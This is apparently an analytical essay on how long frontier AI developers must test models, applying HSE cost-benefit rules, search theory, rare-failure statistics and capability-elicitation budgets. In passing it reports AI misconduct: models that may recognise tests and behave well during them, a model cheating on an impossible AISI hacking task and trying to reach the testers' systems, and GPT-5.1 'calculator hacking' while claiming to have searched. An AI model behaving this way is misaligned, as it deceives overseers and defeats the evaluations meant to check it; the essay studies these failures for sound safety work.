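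HSE expects duty-holders to show that their conclusion holds under reasonable changes in the inputs. It notes that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, in which case exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. A developer that starts from a 1 per cent chance but could not rule out 3 per cent should therefore search for about 100 weeks instead of 78. The disproportion factor also partly compensates for imprecise estimates, which HSE gives as one merit of a larger bias towards safety at higher risks. With a factor of 10 and a starting chance of 0.1 per cent, the developer searches for as long as it would with no disproportion factor and a starting chance of 1 per cent.

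If the team were ten times worse at finding the hazard, with a find rate of 0.005, the first week would be worth only about $50,000 and the plain balance would require no search. A developer could then avoid having to search by hiring incompetent testers. To prevent this, the calculation should use the find rate of a competent team with good methods. A developer can roughly estimate its own team's rate by planting flaws in a model and timing how long the team takes to find them, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

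The example also assumes a single hazard. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a publisher that pays for each proofreading and for each misprint that remains at the end. It should stop when the misprints it expects another reading to catch would cost no more than the reading. In one version, the publisher knows the average number of misprints in such books and how likely each reading is to catch one. It can set the number of readings in advance, because finding misprints does not change how many it should expect to remain. Frontier developers do not know the average number of hazards to expect, so a team that finds three serious ones in its first month should suspect that there are more than it thought and extend the search.

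### When the method cannot find the hazard

The formula assumes that every week of searching is as effective as the first, so a long enough search finds anything. But repeating a method does not help find what that method cannot detect. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, went wrong in this way.

After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the underwater beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches that year and the next also failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they then used Bayes' rule to map where the wreck might still be, given each failed search. Searchers found it in April 2011, within a week of starting near the centre of the area, where the two ships had already listened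 thoroughly for the beacons. Investigators recovered one beacon and connected it to a charged battery, but it made no signal. The crash had probably damaged both beacons.

Stone and colleagues had tried to allow for such problems. They never assumed that a sensor was more than 90 per cent likely to detect its target, because experience had shown that manufacturers and operators tend to give optimistic estimates. They also thought it strange that aircraft had seen no debris for almost six days after the crash, and gave a 70 per cent chance that this part of the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. They estimated a 20 per cent chance that any given beacon had not survived. If the two beacons always survived or failed together, and the ships had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working pair, then hearing nothing at the right spot would raise the chance that both had failed from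 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. Because they doubted the beacons, the team also drew a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck was in one of its most likely areas.

A frontier developer's equivalent of a dead beacon might be a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. Suppose that, in the invented example, there is an even chance that the team's method cannot reveal the hazard at all. On the plain balance, the method then stops being worth its cost after about 18 weeks instead of 32. At that point there is still a 0.7 per cent chance that the hazard exists, whereas the original formula would give 0.4 per cent. A different method with the same find rate and no such blind spot would be worth about $350,000 in its first week, three and a half times its cost. The developer therefore owes fewer weeks of the same testing and more searching by other methods.

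Some search methods have almost no chance of finding certain hazards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Adding a few hundred questions to such a test set would therefore do very little to help find catastrophic harms of this kind.

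### Delay, lost sales and lost benefits

The example counted only the cost of the team's time. In practice, the largest cost of a search may be delaying a product that is ready to sell. Since HSE counts temporary shutdowns as part of the sacrifice, a developer could probably count a delay made solely for testing.

How much a developer could count as a cost of delay depends on whether it loses sales or only postpones them. HSE gives the example of an oil platform that stops for safety work. The oil is still in the ground afterwards, so the company may count interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. A frontier developer has a better case for counting lost sales, because rivals may make its model obsolete within months.

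Suppose that a new model would bring in an extra $10 million of profit a week for 26 weeks. If a rival will overtake it on a fixed date, each week of delay costs the developer $10 million. If the developer can sell it for 26 weeks whenever sales start, the delay costs only the interest on $260 million, which at 10 per cent a year is about $500,000 a week. Even this smaller sum makes one team's first week of searching fail the plain balance, because that week is worth slightly under $500,000 and would now cost $600,000.

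But the developer could put ten teams to work in the same week. If their work did not overlap, they would avert an expected loss of $3.9 million at a cost of $1.5 million. Even if the week's delay lost the full $10 million, the total cost of $11 million would be 2.8 times the benefit, and a disproportion factor of 3 would still require the search. Some of the work would overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, a developer that objects to the delay should first explain why it did not use more people or start earlier. HSE similarly expects companies that cite lost production as a cost to show that they could not have done the work during planned downtime.

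A search can also save the developer money, for example by finding faults that would have annoyed customers. HSE subtracts such savings from the cost. It also counts every safety benefit of a measure, so if a search for one hazard might reveal others, the developer has to include the benefit of finding those too.

HSE does not consider a project's financial viability or the company's ability to pay when judging what is reasonably practicable, so a developer cannot reject 78 team-weeks of searching on the grounds that it would make its model unprofitable. A larger company may still have to search longer if it has more users and therefore more harm to avert.

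Delay can also hurt people outside the company, such as patients whose doctors would have used the model. Under HSE's checklist, the sacrifice includes only the duty-holder's own costs, so the developer could not count these losses. The Ministry of Defence (2019) counts "the loss of defence capability" as a cost of its projects. This is largely consistent with HSE's rule, because providing defence is the ministry's job and the lost capability is its own.

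Patients' losses should arguably count, because a standard that ignores them could cause more deaths than it prevents. But counting them would require the developer to estimate the public benefits of its own product, which it would be tempted to exaggerate. People harmed by the model may also get none of its benefits. HSE does say that a company should not introduce a safety measure whose own risks, when properly controlled, are greater than those it prevents. That would be a good reason not to withdraw a model suddenly from hospitals that depend on it. It is a weaker reason to release a new model early, because doctors who never had it are no worse off than before.

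### Losses too large to weigh

The example set the loss at $1 billion, but some people fear that an advanced AI model could kill everyone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if there were even a negligible chance of this, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The stopping chance would then be zero, and the developer would have to search forever. They argue that reasonable practicability tempers this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may release the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

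This describes how British regulators handle nuclear power stations, but it doesn't fix the calculation, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The reply works only if the developer gives the loss a finite value or relies on something other than the calculation. HSE allows for other arguments, since it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for a decision.

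Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. Under Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem", the expected loss from very unlikely catastrophes can be indefinitely large, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied. The theorem depends on particular assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion, and Nordhaus (2010) stresses that these hold only under limited conditions.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) keeps the loss finite by valuing each existing life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do, and leaving out future generations. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. At that value per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the loss in the invented example were that large, the plain balance would require about 396 team-weeks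 of searching, costing about $40 million. The required search is modest because its length grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

It is also misleading, because after 396 weeks the team would supposedly have only a one in 400 million chance of having missed the hazard. No real method is that reliable. Long before then, the main danger would be that the team's methods could not find the hazard at all.

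Even a finite value can justify searching for extremely unlikely hazards. With $80 quadrillion at stake, a week of searching is worth its cost if the chance of the hazard is above one in 40 billion. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and an imaginative person could list thousands of far-fetched catastrophes that might each justify a week of searching. HSE's restriction to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm would exclude most of them. Applying that restriction requires judgement, but so would estimating such tiny chances.

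A particular test may also not be worth running even when the stakes are large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, even on low estimates of the danger, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to remove the risk of an AI catastrophe completely. Jones also considers how much the spending would achieve. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk, but in some it is not worth spending anything, mainly because the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. A developer that fears a catastrophe therefore has little reason to repeat a test that is unlikely to reveal the hazard. It would do better to develop a different test, or to pay for precautions that work even if nobody finds the hazard, such as a limited release.

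## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

Developers use searches that find nothing to support two different claims. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make a model reveal a stranger's home address and never succeed. The developer may claim that this failure is rare, and can use simple statistics to put an upper limit on how common it could be. It may also want to claim that the model has no other serious hazards, but the 3,000 trials provide almost no evidence for this because it concerns failures nobody listed.

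### The rule of three

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 patients without a serious reaction, it gives the 3 per cent limit in the drug guideline.

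The 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion uses.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Failures this rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

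The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so the true rate could be zero. It also assumes that graders recognise every failure. If graders miss a fifth of failures, 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 2,400 perfectly graded ones, and the limit rises to 0.125 per cent.

If a chatbot reply costs one cent to generate and grade, three million trials cost $30,000, and a frontier developer could hardly call that grossly disproportionate to a serious risk. If each trial is a long agent task that costs $5, the same number of trials costs $15 million, and it is less obvious whether that is grossly disproportionate.

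Kaur calculates how likely a model is to pass all of a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts by luck. A model that failed once in 100 prompts would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, but one that failed once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time.

### What counts as one trial

The rule of three requires independent trials, but test prompts often come in families. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 120 templates with 25 variations each. If answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the limit is roughly 0.34 per cent.

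Asking each question once is also misleading, because a model can refuse a request one time and grant it the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer when the model answered each request 10,000 times.

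In expert red-teaming, a whole campaign counts as one trial, according to Kaur, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the developer knows how reliable it is. Suppose testers report the hazard in nine out of ten models that have it and, by mistake, in one out of ten that don't. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds of the hazard by nine, so a 10 per cent chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. To learn how often testers detect the hazard when it is present, the developer has to run the campaign on models that it knows to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers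 succeed against them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a search that finds no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, measured the chance that each test prompt would produce a given bad answer. It then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set would be to produce that answer.

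Let *Q*(*n*) be the level such that only one prompt in *n* has a higher chance of producing a bad answer. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks as a power of *n*, and it fits the curve to the ten most dangerous test prompts. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing bomb-making instructions, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. Here −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so under the method's assumption it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*. That gives a chance of 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60, for the worst of 100,000. Trying each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no bomb-making instructions.

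Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude. Their prompts were requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model or its data elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

For specific dangerous instructions, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the average error was only about 15 per cent, but those answers may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

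The study's forecasts covered sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses would have to extrapolate a millionfold. The study also assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt.

The assumption about the source matters a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that a test set may lack some rare kind of prompt, in which case the trend among ordinary prompts cannot be used to predict how the model will respond to it. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32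 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures follow the trend. This worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

In other recent work, Angell and colleagues measured rare failures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition needs. They altered a model so that it misbehaved often, then reduced the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives some answer once in ten tries and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the original gives it about once in 10,000. However, they found that harmless-looking changes in a prompt's wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude,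 so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts.

That technique requires access to the model's internal workings. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use one that only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. They generate random prompts by a fixed recipe, keep those with the worst answers, vary them slightly and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 10,000 of the original prompts. They used this method to measure how often models produce absurdly long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The results apply to their artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

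### Hazards that are not on the list

These methods don't help with failures that nobody is measuring. For those, statisticians look at how often a search finds the same things again. In 1953 I. J. Good published what is now called the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the share of observations so far whose type has appeared only once.

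Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks and sorts them into 30 types, ten of which appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type is about 10/200, or 5 per cent. This estimate comes from setting aside each attack in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. For ten of them it doesn't, so one attack in twenty would have been new to a team that had seen the rest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error for this estimate that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing the margin tenfold takes a hundred times as many observations.

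Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. He ran one on software that reads image files and counted the distinct paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The program never crashed. Because a new kind of crash would have meant a new path, these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause such a crash.

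An AI developer could copy this by sorting every answer, including harmless ones, into kinds of behaviour. It is hard to decide what counts as a kind, though. A computer gives each path through a program an exact label, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether two odd answers are odd in the same way. The estimate is 100 per cent if every answer counts as its own kind, and it soon falls to zero if the only kinds are "fine" and "not fine". The developer should therefore fix the categories before it sees the results.

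Capture–recapture estimates how many hazards remain, and ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and a second, working independently, finds 15, of which ten are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it presumably found about half of all hazards, which puts the total at 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small numbers, known as the Chapman estimate:

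total = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

Software engineers have long used this method to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. One set of experiments tested such estimates on documents into which researchers had reinserted 15 to 29 known defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, so a developer with two red teams should treat its estimate as rough.

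The Chapman estimate, which uses the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate the total number of flaws, is uninformative when both teams find nothing. It is then (1 × 1) ÷ 1 − 1, which is zero however well the teams searched. Planting known flaws in the model solves part of this problem. If a team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and no others, that is some evidence that few flaws of that sort remain, but it is no evidence about flaws that the planters couldn't imagine.

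Overlap is also misleading when the teams search in similar ways. Two teams that work from the same published list of attacks might find the same 20 hazards, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero remaining hazards. Hazards that are easy to find have a similar effect, because both teams tend to find them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the teams have very different skills, their findings may overlap so little that the estimate is too high, but that is a much safer error.

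In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched more directly for unlisted misbehaviour. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they had an automated system audit about 700,000 replies from real ChatGPT conversations, and it found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that at most ten new kinds existed and that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that no new kind occurred in more than one in 35,000 replies.

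At that rate, a misbehaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies on average, and very probably at least ten times. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower for a single listed failure that graders could recognise every time. A misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur 28,000 times in a billion replies. The evidence that the audit catches everything it should is also thin, consisting mainly of one past case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The audit would have caught this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common.

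### Differences between testing and real use

A clean result applies directly only to the prompts that the testers used. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The attack prompts may be more like real attacks than like these queries, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Without some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use.

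Williams and colleagues therefore also took conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. This predicted the rates of many known misbehaviours fairly well. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the real product. Their sample left out business customers, programmers who reach the model through their own software, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their chats. People planning something harmful may be more likely than most to refuse that permission.

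Usage also changes while a model is on sale. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was on sale than from one model to the next, although adjustments OpenAI made during that time may explain some of the variation.

Attackers add a further difficulty because they choose their prompts according to what worked before. Good red-teamers do the same, so the share of their attacks that succeed is not a failure rate. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose the next test, makes this point about its own findings. Böhme found that the Good–Turing estimate remained reasonably accurate with a fuzzer that adapts in this way, but progress could still jump without warning. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes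 later was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. A new way of getting around a model's refusals could similarly expose many hazards at once, just after the search seemed to have stopped finding them.

Search results from one version of a model also don't carry over to the next. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that an estimate of remaining security flaws may have little value if programmers are changing the code quickly, because they add new flaws faster than they fix old ones. Developers will be most tempted to rely on old results from expert red-teaming, because repeating a month of it is expensive, while automated tests are cheap to rerun.

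### What a developer can claim and when it can stop

A sound claim about a listed failure includes the model version, the source of the prompts, the number of independent trials and the share of known failures that the graders catch. For example, a developer might run three million independent trials on conversations sampled from last month's users and find no failures, using graders who catch 90 per cent of planted cases. It could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure occurs less than once in 900,000 conversations of that kind. It could not claim that the model is safe, or that a determined attacker would trigger the failure as rarely as an ordinary user. Developers seldom publish enough for anyone to check even the narrower claim. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers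 of failures and trials.

This also provides a stopping rule, much like the car makers' validation target. The developer divides the number of failures it could accept by the expected number of uses, then runs enough trials to exclude any higher rate. If it could accept 100 wrongly deleted files in 100 million tasks, it needs three million clean trials. It should set the number of trials in advance and report every batch, because a developer that keeps running batches will eventually get a clean one by luck. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, but there is about a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 14 batches is clean. If a trial fails and the developer fixes the fault, it should start again with new prompts, since the fix may work only on the old ones.

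For unlisted hazards, the developer can at most say that its methods have almost stopped finding anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers could set the Good–Turing estimate a program must reach. *WM-Cov* (2026), on simulated tests of self-driving cars, requires that recent runs have added little new coverage and revealed few new kinds of failure, that the estimated failure rate has a narrow margin of error, and that no required category still has gaps.

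Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, tested a rule of this sort on 218 projects in which members of the public looked for software bugs. In their worked example, testers had found 12 bugs in 22 sightings, and seven of the bugs had appeared only once. The chance that the next sighting would be new was therefore 7/22, or 32 per cent. Dividing 12 by the remaining 68 per cent gives about 18 bugs in total, and correcting for some bugs being harder to find raises this to 24, so the project should continue. One version of their rule closed a project once testers had found as many bugs as it predicted and the prediction had held steady for two successive batches of reports. In the median project, this found every bug and saved 30 per cent of the cost. But "every bug" appears to mean every bug reported by the end of the original project,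 so bugs that nobody found didn't count against the rule.

A rule like this shows when a method has stopped finding anything new, but not whether a different method would be worth its cost. It also gives a new way to make the model swear the same weight as a new way to make it help with a nerve agent.

For the most serious misuse, one success in a billion attempts could be too many. Ruling out that rate by testing would take three billion trials without a success, run by attackers as inventive as the real ones, and no developer can arrange that. A developer would need another kind of evidence, such as good reason to believe that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

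## How hard a developer must try to bring out a model's capabilities

A developer usually argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability by showing that the model failed a capability test. But the model might have passed with clearer instructions, a missing tool or another hour. If its successes are genuine, the score is a lower bound on its ability, and the size of the elicitation gap (the difference between the score and what the model could achieve) is unknown. No test supplies the upper bound a developer would need to claim that its model cannot run a cyberattack, so the developer can only try hard to make the model succeed and report how hard it tried.

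A test score isn't reliable even as a lower bound on a model's capabilities if the model cheated or had already seen the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally set a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to catch cheating but warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so testers should check a surprising success before counting it.

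### How effort raises the score

Clearer instructions help a model that misreads the task. Tools let a model correct its mistakes. For example, a model that can run its own attack code can use the error messages to fix it. Agent software is the program around the model that carries out its commands, returns the results and selects which text the model sees. It matters most in long tasks, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers commonly have the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. Fine-tuning can teach the model to apply what it already knows to the task.

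In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues, some of them at the research group Epoch AI, surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training. Most raised test scores as much as using five times the training computation would have, and typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, though the models studied are now obsolete. Some changes to the set-up make little difference. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks, the software explained only a small share of the change in its estimates.

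The computing budget, usually measured in tokens (words or parts of words), now makes a large difference to some scores. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models far more tokens or steps than usual on hacking tasks. Until late 2025, a bigger budget had mostly just raised the cost, because models lost track of what they were doing. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

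In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50 per cent at about 650 million tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, an attempt with 650 million would cost about $800, and five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of one AISI set, would cost about $280,000. A frontier developer could hardly call that grossly disproportionate if the result might change its safeguards against hacking. But reaching 70 per cent would cost about 13 times as much, or about $3.7 million.

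Extra computing helps much less in some subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column below restates each gain as the gain from a tenfold increase in budget, assuming that every doubling adds the same amount.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
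|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typed commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

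TerminalBench scores barely rose, but the budget increased by only a little more than a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 if they didn't. This matters for misuse because a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a would-be poisoner may have no safe way to check a recipe. Testers should therefore give the model the feedback a misuser would have.

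McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same budget. The ten shorter attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath they helped little on average, and the three newest models did worse with them. A developer that reuses last year's best method may therefore underestimate what this year's model can do.

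Testers sometimes limit the token budget on purpose. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the trend. A score obtained under such a limit is useful for tracking progress but unsuitable as evidence that a model is safe. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, warns that a hacking score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". A developer should therefore publish the score at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising at the largest one.

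AISI also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A developer can miss gains of this kind if it stops testing a model before training ends.

### Four standards for enough effort

**A developer could try as hard as ordinary users will.** This standard suits accidents and bad advice. To learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a developer should ask questions as patients do and use the product's normal settings. Most of the work is collecting realistic questions and having doctors grade the answers. Trying harder could even give misleading results. On HealthBench, ten attempts produced at least one answer above a set quality level 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single long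 attempt. A patient sees one answer, so crediting the model with the best of ten would make it look safer than it is. Ordinary use is a poor guide to hacking risks, because few customers will spend a week building agent software to break into a bank.

**A developer must try as hard as a capable and well-funded misuser could.** The cost of meeting this standard depends on how much each further attempt would cost the misuser. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.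 The network also had no security team watching it, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

Suppose a ransomware gang has $100,000 to spend on a different model and each attempt costs $50. The gang can afford 2,000 attempts, and if one in 1,000 works, its chance of at least one success is about 86 per cent. The developer might want 95 per cent confidence that the gang's chance is no higher than 5 per cent. To get that, it would have to rule out any success rate above about one in 39,000, which takes about 117,000 attempts with no successes. At $50 each, those attempts would cost $5.8 million, or 58 times the gang's budget.

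The developer can reduce this cost by measuring partial progress. AISI divides one of its simulated attacks into 32 steps, so testers can distinguish a model that always gets stuck at step 5 from one that often reaches step 31. A few hundred attempts that all end early are much more reassuring than the same number recorded only as failures. The calculation also treats every attempt as independent, but a real gang would learn from its failures. The developer may therefore do better to spend money on skilled testers who learn from failed attempts than on thousands of identical runs.

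The developer should also consider what access a misuser would have. A gang that rents the model can write its own agent software but can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that service. A spy agency that steals the model can fine-tune it freely, so testers assessing the danger of theft should fine-tune it too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also refers to misusers' realistic abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of twelve company policies.

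**Under this standard, a developer must make the attempts to bring out a model's capabilities that will become cheap during the model's life.** An attempt that costs $5,000 is too expensive for most teenage hackers. If the price of computing halves every six months, it will cost about $310 in two years. Meeting this standard at release means paying today's prices for attempts that few people can yet afford. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can often wait, test again every few months and add safeguards when the danger grows. A developer that publishes the model for download can't take it back, so it should do this testing before release.

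A developer can't test a model with agent software that doesn't exist yet, but it can leave a margin for it. In AISI's illustration, a tenfold increase in budget adds about 18 percentage points to the success rate. A developer that would add safeguards at a 50 per cent success rate could instead add them at 32 per cent, to allow for future improvements that large. The size of the margin is a judgement, but leaving one requires no extra testing.

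A developer could be required to keep trying **until further effort stops raising the score**. Under this standard, nobody has to guess who the misuser is. It would be easy to meet for medical conversations, because all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. For hacking, it might require endless testing. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as level once a tenfold increase in the token budget would add less than one point, and none of the ten models they examined on short hacking tasks had leveled off at 50 million tokens.

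A score can also stop rising because the testers are using the wrong kind of effort. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested AI agents on both carrying out and investigating computer attacks. In the investigations, agents given a larger budget often used it for extra searches after they had already missed the key clue. A better prompt or tool might have helped them find it. A developer should therefore try another kind of effort before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

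Irregular has suggested using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, 100 attempts at $10 each produce 5 successes, at $200 per success. Raising the limit to $30 per attempt produces 20 successes at $150 each, and raising it to $60 produces 24 at $250 each. The cost per success is lowest at the $30 limit, and AISI presents this low point as a way to choose a budget without overspending. It is a good guess at what a criminal with many possible victims would spend, but a spy targeting one particular ministry would pay for the longer attempts.

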